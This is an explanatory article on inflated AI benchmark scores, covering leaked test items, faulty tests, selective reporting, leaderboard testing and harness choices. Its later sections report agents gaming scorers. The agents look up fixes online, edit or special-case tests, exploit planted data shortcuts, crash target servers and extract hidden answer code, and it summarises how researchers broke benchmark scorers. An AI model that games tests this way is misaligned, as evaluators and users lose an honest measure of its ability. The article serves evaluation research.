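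The WinoGrande matches are false positives. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can infer the other. Some matches on DROP, a reading test, may be false positives for a similar reason, because the test has several predictable questions about each passage and the prompt already contains one passage.

Finding no matches doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test items. A model may have learned from an item without being able to reproduce it, and the strict rule doesn't count paraphrases. The length limit also varied from 256 tokens on MMLU to 4,096 on GPQA, so comparing leak rates between benchmarks is risky.

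Baidu's 5 November announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), calls the model "a clean research baseline" for measuring what a training method adds. Researchers can't safely measure that on tests the model can recite. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that later training can bring back an advantage from leaked questions, which a researcher could mistake for the effect of a new method. *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the training data included web pages, code repositories and synthetic question-and-answer data. Any of these could have accidentally included benchmark files. Baidu doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the findings.

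### The Anti-Hack score

To see how far scores depend on leaked items, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recomputes them with every leaked item marked wrong:

Anti-Hack score = (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_N u_N) / N

Here s is the mark for an item, u is 0 if the item leaked and 1 if it didn't, and N is the number of items in the whole test. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average falls by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3. False positives on WinoGrande account for more than a third of the DeepSeek and Hy3 losses.

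The adjusted score is a conservative floor because a model may be able to solve an item that it has also seen. The published figures are detailed enough to work out how ERNIE did on the leaked items and on the rest. These are its approximate scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Reported | Anti-Hack | Leaked items only | Other items only | The three other models, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
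| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99 | 97 | 88–96 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92 | 86 | 72–85 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76 | 50 | 48–51 |

The Anti-Hack rule marks leaked items wrong, which takes 74 points off ERNIE's GSM8K score, but the model still solved about 86% of the problems it didn't recite. If it would have done equally well on the leaked ones, exposure added about 5 points. On GPQA the same reasoning gives about 9 points, nearly all of ERNIE's lead. If the leaked items are dropped from every benchmark instead, ERNIE's overall average is about 84, still in first place. Its fall to last place under the rule is therefore not good evidence that it is the weakest of the four.

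But 84 is probably too high. The items ERNIE didn't recite may include leaks that the probe missed. Training on leaked questions can also improve a model's answers to the others, as it did on the murder mysteries in MuSR. There may also be too few items left to measure much. In HumanEval, only six of the 164 problems didn't count as leaked.

The floor also applies only to leaks that the matching rule catches. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but stricter tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but gave a matching solution for only 6.1%, so it lost just six points on HumanEval+. If reproducing the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's overall average falls to 60.9.

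### Rules that the agent was never given

Recall is harder to recognise in agents, because they carry out tasks instead of answering set questions. In a November 2026 report that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research used Terminal-Bench to study Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, with tests that the agents can't see. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in those tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor, K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still followed the original rule.

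Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 as a post-trained version of K3. The two models therefore share their pre-training, so the difference between them probably comes from the later training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in two settings. In one, the models simply worked on the tasks. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions. These are the tasks on which each model stated at least one apparent hidden rule, according to an automatic judge:

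| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working on the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

If the models were equally likely to state such rules while working, a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen only about 2% of the time. The larger counts in the second setting are harder to interpret, because a model that has to list instructions may invent plausible ones. K3's six tasks could come from lucky guesses, errors by the judge or some exposure of its own.

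Some hidden rules are also easy to guess. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. K3.1 listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks, but textbooks on choral writing also give such ranges. A chemistry task provides more suspicious evidence. K3.1 considered an extra correction and had a physical reason for concern, but left the correction out because its instructions supposedly forbade it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the hidden test accepted the answer.

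The best evidence of exposure is that K3.1 keeps following a rule that the task now contradicts. If the model were guessing from the instructions, its output would have changed when they did. This evidence isn't enough to work out how many points the model gained, because K3.1 might have passed some of these tasks anyway. Moonshot doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

An audit of a model's output can also reveal signs of targeted training. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 constantly referred to a "grader" during biology tasks, even when there wasn't one. This suggests heavy training on automatically graded tasks, but not exposure to any particular test.

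### Tests that reject correct work

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", even though it was meant to be a cleaned-up benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped screen its 500 tasks, and three people reviewed each one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% despite this screening.

When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The news site The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the others are sound. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

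Ganhotra describes two kinds of faulty test. A narrow test requires an implementation detail that the task doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. A wide test checks for behaviour that the task doesn't require.

These faults can make scores understate a model's ability, and they can also reward recall. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 repairs, 20 of which pass only if the model uses a function name that the task doesn't state. An old model can do 70 of the repairs correctly, including 14 of those 20, but never guesses the right name, so it scores 56. A new model is no more capable but saw the names in training, so it scores 70. The whole 14-point gain comes from having seen the names, but 70 is the more accurate measure of what both models can do.

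Fixing faulty tests has a similar effect on scores without any leak. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to the forum post *every benchmark is broken*, reviewers had already spent an average of three hours on each task. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, although no agent had changed. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.958 between old and new, so the faulty version would have been nearly as useful to a buyer who only wanted to know which agent was best.

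Too little time or memory can also make a capable agent fail. The announcement of Terminal-Bench 4.0 says that the new version adjusts the time and memory limits and that agents now run out of time less often. The new version also removes tasks that had become too easy, which by itself lowers scores, so scores may differ between versions even if the agents are the same.

In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It had audited the public tasks, had five software engineers review each one it flagged, and concluded that about 30% were broken. Ganhotra notes that the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have remembered solutions from its training data, but it could also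 have been lucky or passed because some tests were too lenient.

At most 30 points of that 57-point rise could have come from broken tasks, so at least 27 came from sound ones. Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes a score also report the audit results and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks, so others can't calculate that second score.

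Even a score on the sound tasks wouldn't show how much of the rise was real, because their solutions are public too. OpenAI acknowledged evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro in its launch notes for GPT-5.5. An audit can show that a model has seen a task, but not whether the model would have failed it otherwise. Testing that directly would require training the same model without the leaked tasks, which only the developer can do for a frontier model.

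## Leaderboards, selective reporting and test set-ups

Developers can raise a model's published score without changing the model, because they decide which results to publish. They can choose among versions of the model, benchmarks, or ways of running the same test.

### The best of 27 attempts

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, so that their scores differ only by normally distributed measurement error. On average, the highest score will be about 2.0 standard deviations above the versions' true level. On Sums-100, this error has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so if the true level is 60%, the best score should be about 70%.

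The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of three scores is 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 too high.

If the versions also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will be about 14 points above the average. Correcting for regressional error halves that lead, so about 7 points are real. Those 7 points mean only that the version is better at this test, which may not make it better for users.

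### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on votes. Members of the public send a request to two unnamed models and choose the better reply. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

where π is a model's strength. The leaderboard converts strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests with the other model.

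*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about 2 million contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model without having to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

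*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much luck affects scores, in which one Cohere model was entered twice under different names. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will still choose the higher one. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

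The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper's results are inconsistent. The summary says that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. The first figure requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena complains that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical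 models would score about 14 points too high. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that luck alone can add 50 or 100 points.

LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as people keep voting after the release. In its first reply, it said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This answer disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, who thought it skipped over the paper's point. Under this policy, a company can still test 27 versions and release the one with the best score.

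Arena's current leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions of a model in private. It marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. The new votes correct for luck in the private tests, but not for a developer fitting the model to voters' tastes.

### Training for the voters

Companies that test models on the leaderboard also collect the requests people type, some of which are later repeated. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

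"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on training mixtures of the same size but with different shares of data from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. GPT-4o compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the leaderboard. The copy trained with no leaderboard data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Their MMLU scores differed little, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

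Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's, but that agreement may not hold for models trained to do well on one of them. MMLU is also a poor test of transfer here, because training on conversations could make a model much better at conversation without teaching it any of the facts that MMLU tests. A better check would be to have people judge the model's replies to requests from a different chatbot service.

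The operator doesn't see such training as a problem. According to The Decoder, it said that if pre-release testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people prefer a model's replies, provided the public can use the model that won the votes.

### The Llama 4 model that people couldn't download

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison 2025). That version ranked second, but Meta had released a different one. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025).

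LMArena then added the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied manipulating the scores.

A fall from second to 32nd is too large to be luck. The experimental version was probably much better at winning votes, and fresh votes wouldn't have removed that advantage. Some of the advantage came from presentation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version dropped to fifth after an adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so voters must also have liked something the adjustment doesn't cover, perhaps a friendlier tone or more helpful content.

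Whichever of these it was, people who downloaded Llama 4 didn't get the gain, because it came from a different model. The released version wasn't weak at everything, though. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. Arena now requires a company that previews a model on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that it will release the same one.

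### Using one test set many times

Researchers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by using each score to decide what to try next. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues calculated how large the resulting error can be. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n items, the largest error among the k scores grows roughly like √(log k / n). If each model depends on the earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, these expressions are about 0.03 and 0.32.

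In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a simple attack on leaderboards that produces errors of the larger kind. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of answers chosen by coin flips. The best set will get about 55% right. But if the attacker keeps every set that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined answers will get about 71% right. The same method would get 50% on new questions. To prevent this, Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

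In practice, the damage seems to be much smaller. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and uses another part for the final ranking. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores for more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This agrees with the results on the remade ImageNet test, where later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. One likely reason is that people mostly submit sensible models, which tend to make the same mistakes, so there is less room for one model to outscore another by luck.

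The Kaggle result is only partly reassuring about language models. Entrants knew that the hidden part of the test data would decide who won, which gave them a reason not to overfit to the visible part. A developer whose customers look at the visible score has no such reason. Also, the two parts usually came from the same source, so comparing them would not reveal targeted training.

### Choosing which benchmarks to publicise

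A developer can also run many benchmarks and publicise only the best results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor, and the difference between their scores on each of 20 benchmarks has a standard error of 3 points. The average difference over all 20 should be close to zero. If the developer publishes only the five best results, the average published gain will be about 3.6 points.

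*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. OpenAI publicised ten benchmarks it had created.

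Developers also described the same test differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements presented LiveCodeBench as a test of programming, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning. This makes it easy for developers to claim a gain in whichever ability they want to advertise.

The study covers only what developers published, so it doesn't show that anyone hid bad results. Some of the variety in benchmarks is justified, since a model that handles pictures needs different tests from one that writes code. But because of that variety, readers often can't compare a new model with a competitor, or check whether the developer dropped a benchmark on which its last model did better. Developers would solve most of this problem by publishing their list of benchmarks before running them.

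Two companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined the tables published with four model launches in one week of September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Marie also found that developers often copied competitors' scores from other announcements or leaderboards. He does not object to this if the tests were run in the same way, but a developer may spend weeks tuning the set-up for its own model and then compare the result with a rival's score from a less favourable set-up.

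### How much the harness matters

The harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory during a test, can change a score as much as a new model does. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its own harness, test environments and token limits for the benchmark, and scores rose significantly. It retested the main models and now shows only the new results by default. A chart that combined the old and new scores would make the effect of the upgrade look like progress in the models.

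Some score differences come from faults. Several companies sell access to the same open models, and The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, through some companies and under 40% through others. Cut-off replies and wrongly transmitted settings were among the causes of such differences. Fixing such a fault raises the score without improving the model, but it corrects a wrong score and helps users of the faulty service.

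### Two scores for one model on one day

The best-known dispute about harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published results from two harnesses. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every company's models. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. These are some of Astra's scores, in per cent, by how much reasoning the model was set to do:

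| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises a long history, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of dropping the oldest part. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best Standard run.

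OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

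OpenAI reported the 99.9% in its launch post for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain from Sol to Astra is 54.9 points, not 92.1. That is still a very large gain, and a change of harness can't explain it. If the adapter tripled Sol's 7.8%, as it had tripled the public score, Sol would reach about 23% and Astra would lead by about 77 points. This is a rough estimate because Sol's results with the new settings are for different games.

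OpenAI also chose among reasoning settings when reporting scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in the launch post that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The Next Web reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter's run at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches its run at high effort. The choice added little more than a point here. The choice matters more when scores vary widely between settings, and customers can't always reproduce the resulting score. OpenAI raised Sol's published score on a security benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% by using a reasoning level that it doesn't sell, and told Fortune that it was looking into reversing the change.

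### When a better harness is an improvement

ARC Prize and OpenAI are making different claims, and each uses a harness that suits its claim. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI wants to show what its product can do. For someone who uses Astra with retained reasoning and compaction, a score from a harness without them is too low.

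By the transfer criterion, a better harness is a product improvement if customers get it and it helps with the work they do. If a developer gives its model a calculator for Sums-100 and includes the calculator in the product, it will help customers with every kind of arithmetic. If the developer instead adds a prompt with a worked solution for each of the benchmark's eight kinds of problem, the score may rise just as much, but the gain won't extend to a ninth kind. An evaluator can tell the two apart by testing each harness on tasks its designers weren't trying to solve.

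Retained reasoning and compaction look more like the calculator. Neither contains information about the games, and any developer who pays for access to the model can use them. Astra's 99.9% score was also on games that ARC Prize hasn't published. But OpenAI investigated the settings because its scores on this benchmark were low, and we can't infer from a threefold gain on puzzle games how much the settings would help with a week of programming. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels when it ran in a harness built by Nvidia. Whether that was a general improvement depends on how much the harness helps Opus 5 with other tasks.

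Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. A result like that can show what is possible, but few customers would pay for the same performance. The adapter doesn't have this problem, since it was cheaper than the Standard harness. A more likely problem is that a company will connect Astra to its own software, which may discard the model's reasoning between requests. On long tasks, the same model could then perform much worse than the company would expect from the 99.9% score.

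## Agents that satisfy the scorer without doing the task

The harness also determines what an agent can reach while it works. A model that only answers questions can affect its score only through the text it submits. An agent runs programs and often browses the web, so it may be able to reach the answer or the scoring program. It can look up a solution instead of working one out, write software that works only on the scorer's checks, or interfere with the scoring. An agent can do these things even if the test wasn't in its training data, so an audit of that data wouldn't reveal them.

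Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found agents that satisfied the scorer without doing the task. On one security benchmark, some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the weakness named in the task. Cheating produced the success in at least 4.8% of the records for that benchmark, but the figures found for Cybench (another security test) and SWE-bench Verified were 0.3% or lower.

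People who submit agents can cheat too. Terminal-Bench removed one entry from its leaderboard because the agent's program contained encrypted solutions. When another agent fetched solutions from the web during the test, Terminal-Bench changed its scores for those attempts to zero.

### Answers looked up during the test

Programming benchmarks built from old bugs are easy to cheat on because the fixes are public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study by Cursor, which sells a programming tool. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them the agent had found the fix on the web, and in 9% in the project's stored history. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes instead of working them out.

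Cursor then removed the history, blocked the internet except for software packages, and ran the tests again. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark and model | Open access | Restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
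| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 |

About 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieved fixes, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of the bugs behind those 55 points by itself. Marking every retrieved answer wrong would therefore understate its ability, as the Anti-Hack score did for ERNIE.

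Restricting access has a larger effect on measured progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 with restricted access, so about 40% of the gain remained. Composer 2.5 was level with GPT-5.4 with open access but 3.6 points behind with restricted access. NIST warns about this kind of unfairness, where a test penalises models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

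Some of the drop in scores may come from losing access to documentation, which programmers legitimately use. But Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that legitimate uses of the web mattered little on these tasks. Jain gives no margins of error and notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat. Cursor has its own benchmark of private code to promote, but the result it published was worst for its own model.

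Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that one leading model's score fell by 21.48 points after a second group closed similar leaks in SWE-bench Pro. This drop is harder to attribute to the closed leaks alone, because *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the group also revised 102 of the tasks.

Blocking one way to find the answer may not stop an agent from finding it another way. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a set of training tasks from which the developers had removed the stored history. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent fetched the project or the fix from the web instead. In another set of tasks, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from such fetches. A model that trains on tasks like these may learn to look for an existing answer before trying to solve the problem.

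CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes running coding tests entirely offline, and security tests with access to software packages and a list of approved websites. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which to use, so CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' records.

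### What tests allow and what agents did

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed that a program could score 100%, or very nearly, on six agent benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth without solving a single task (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, extended the work to ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine. A common fault was that the scorer relied on results from an environment the agent could alter.

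The attacks used only information and actions available to an agent during a test, but the system that designed them had studied the scoring code beforehand and was told to find a way around it. The results show the highest score that someone could get without doing the work, but they aren't evidence that any published score came about this way.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) replayed 142 successful attempts from eight leaderboard entries on Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks that the Berkeley system beat almost completely, and confirmed cheating in four of the attempts (2.8%). The audit seems to look for wrong solutions that pass, so it may not count correct solutions copied from the web as cheating. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Laguna models found that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable,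 patched them, and found no significant cheating in its own runs, although a developer has an interest in that result.

Other models did exploit such faults. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' history. If it had failed all of those tasks instead, its score would have been about 61%.

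In the Berkeley study, repairing a benchmark stopped the original attack, but the system usually found another. Only four of the ten benchmarks became much harder to beat after one round of repairs, and those four already kept the agent and the scorer well apart. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a stricter design that blocks all network access except to the model and scores each code fix in a clean environment. Even so, *Auditing Reward Hackability* found false solutions that passed 23 of the 100 tasks it sampled from that benchmark. One was a security setting that rejected only the two inputs the tests tried.

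### Tests with no honest way to pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily agents cheat, using programming tasks altered so that their tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but a test passes only if it returns 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat, and the ideal score is zero.

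In one version of the tasks, the researchers changed a single expected answer. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in the first version and 54% in the second. These are the rates for three models on the second version, in per cent:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with a way to report a bad task |
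| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 66 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | 55 | much smaller fall than the others |
| o3 | 49 | – | 12 |

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that detected the test and returned a special answer for it. Cheating rates also depended on the task and the instructions, so a rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another. On short contest problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. On contest problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest ones.

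These rates don't translate directly into inflated benchmark scores. The agents could read and edit the tests, and hiding the tests, as many real benchmarks do, reduced successful cheating almost to zero. The tasks were also impossible, whereas an agent on an ordinary benchmark can usually succeed without cheating.

### Tests with an optional shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task they could do honestly or by using a shortcut the researchers had planted. Each agent had to write a program that made predictions from a table of data, and could check the program's score on a public test without limit. The shortcut improved the public score but didn't help on a second, hidden test.

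In one task, the number to predict was

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is a row's measurements, β the weights that a program can learn from them, and b an offset shared by all rows from the same source. It's as if each row recorded one day's sales at a shop, and some shops always sold more than others. The public test used the same shops as the training data, so a program could look up each shop's usual level. The hidden test used new shops, for which only the measurements helped. A second task planted near-copies of the public test's rows in the training data. A third had nothing to learn at all, so the honest result was 50%.

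Half the runs included a rule against relying on such shortcuts. AI judges classified these shares of runs as cheating, in per cent:

| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |

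The overall rate was 57.1%, and the rule lowered it by only 6.2 points on average. Kimi's low rate is misleading because Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%. A judge from a model family that wasn't among the agents gave a similar overall rate, 59.5%.

The column with the rule is the better measure of cheating. Without the rule, agents were told to get the best public score and not to use the public test's answers. Looking up a shop's level in the *training* data breaks neither instruction, and it's even good practice for a company that will only make predictions about the same shops. The gain fails to count as real improvement only if the claim covers new shops. The judges could also count a run as cheating because of the gap between its two scores, even if the agent had made an honest mistake.

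Prasad and colleagues report that agents usually recognised what they were doing. In runs that both judges called cheating, six of the seven models showed awareness at least 88% of the time. But showing awareness often meant only describing the shortcut. DeepSeek presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of such runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%.

### Three time horizons for one model

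Cheating can also make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer to one task.

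METR calculated the horizon under three rules. To see what each assumes, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats:

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | What the rule assumes about the four cheats | METR's estimate for Sol (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 3/10 = 30% | Honest attempts would all have failed | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
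| Not at all | 3/6 = 50% | Honest attempts would have gone as well as the other six | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 7/10 = 70% | Honest attempts would all have succeeded, or cheating is just as good | Over 270 hours |

In the example, the horizon would be below 20 hours under the first rule, 20 hours under the second and longer under the third. The first and third rules assume the extremes, so an honest result should lie between them. For Sol, that range is too wide to be useful, because the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

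METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It usually counts cheats as failures, but the result then depends on how many cheats it detects. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take people a day at most.

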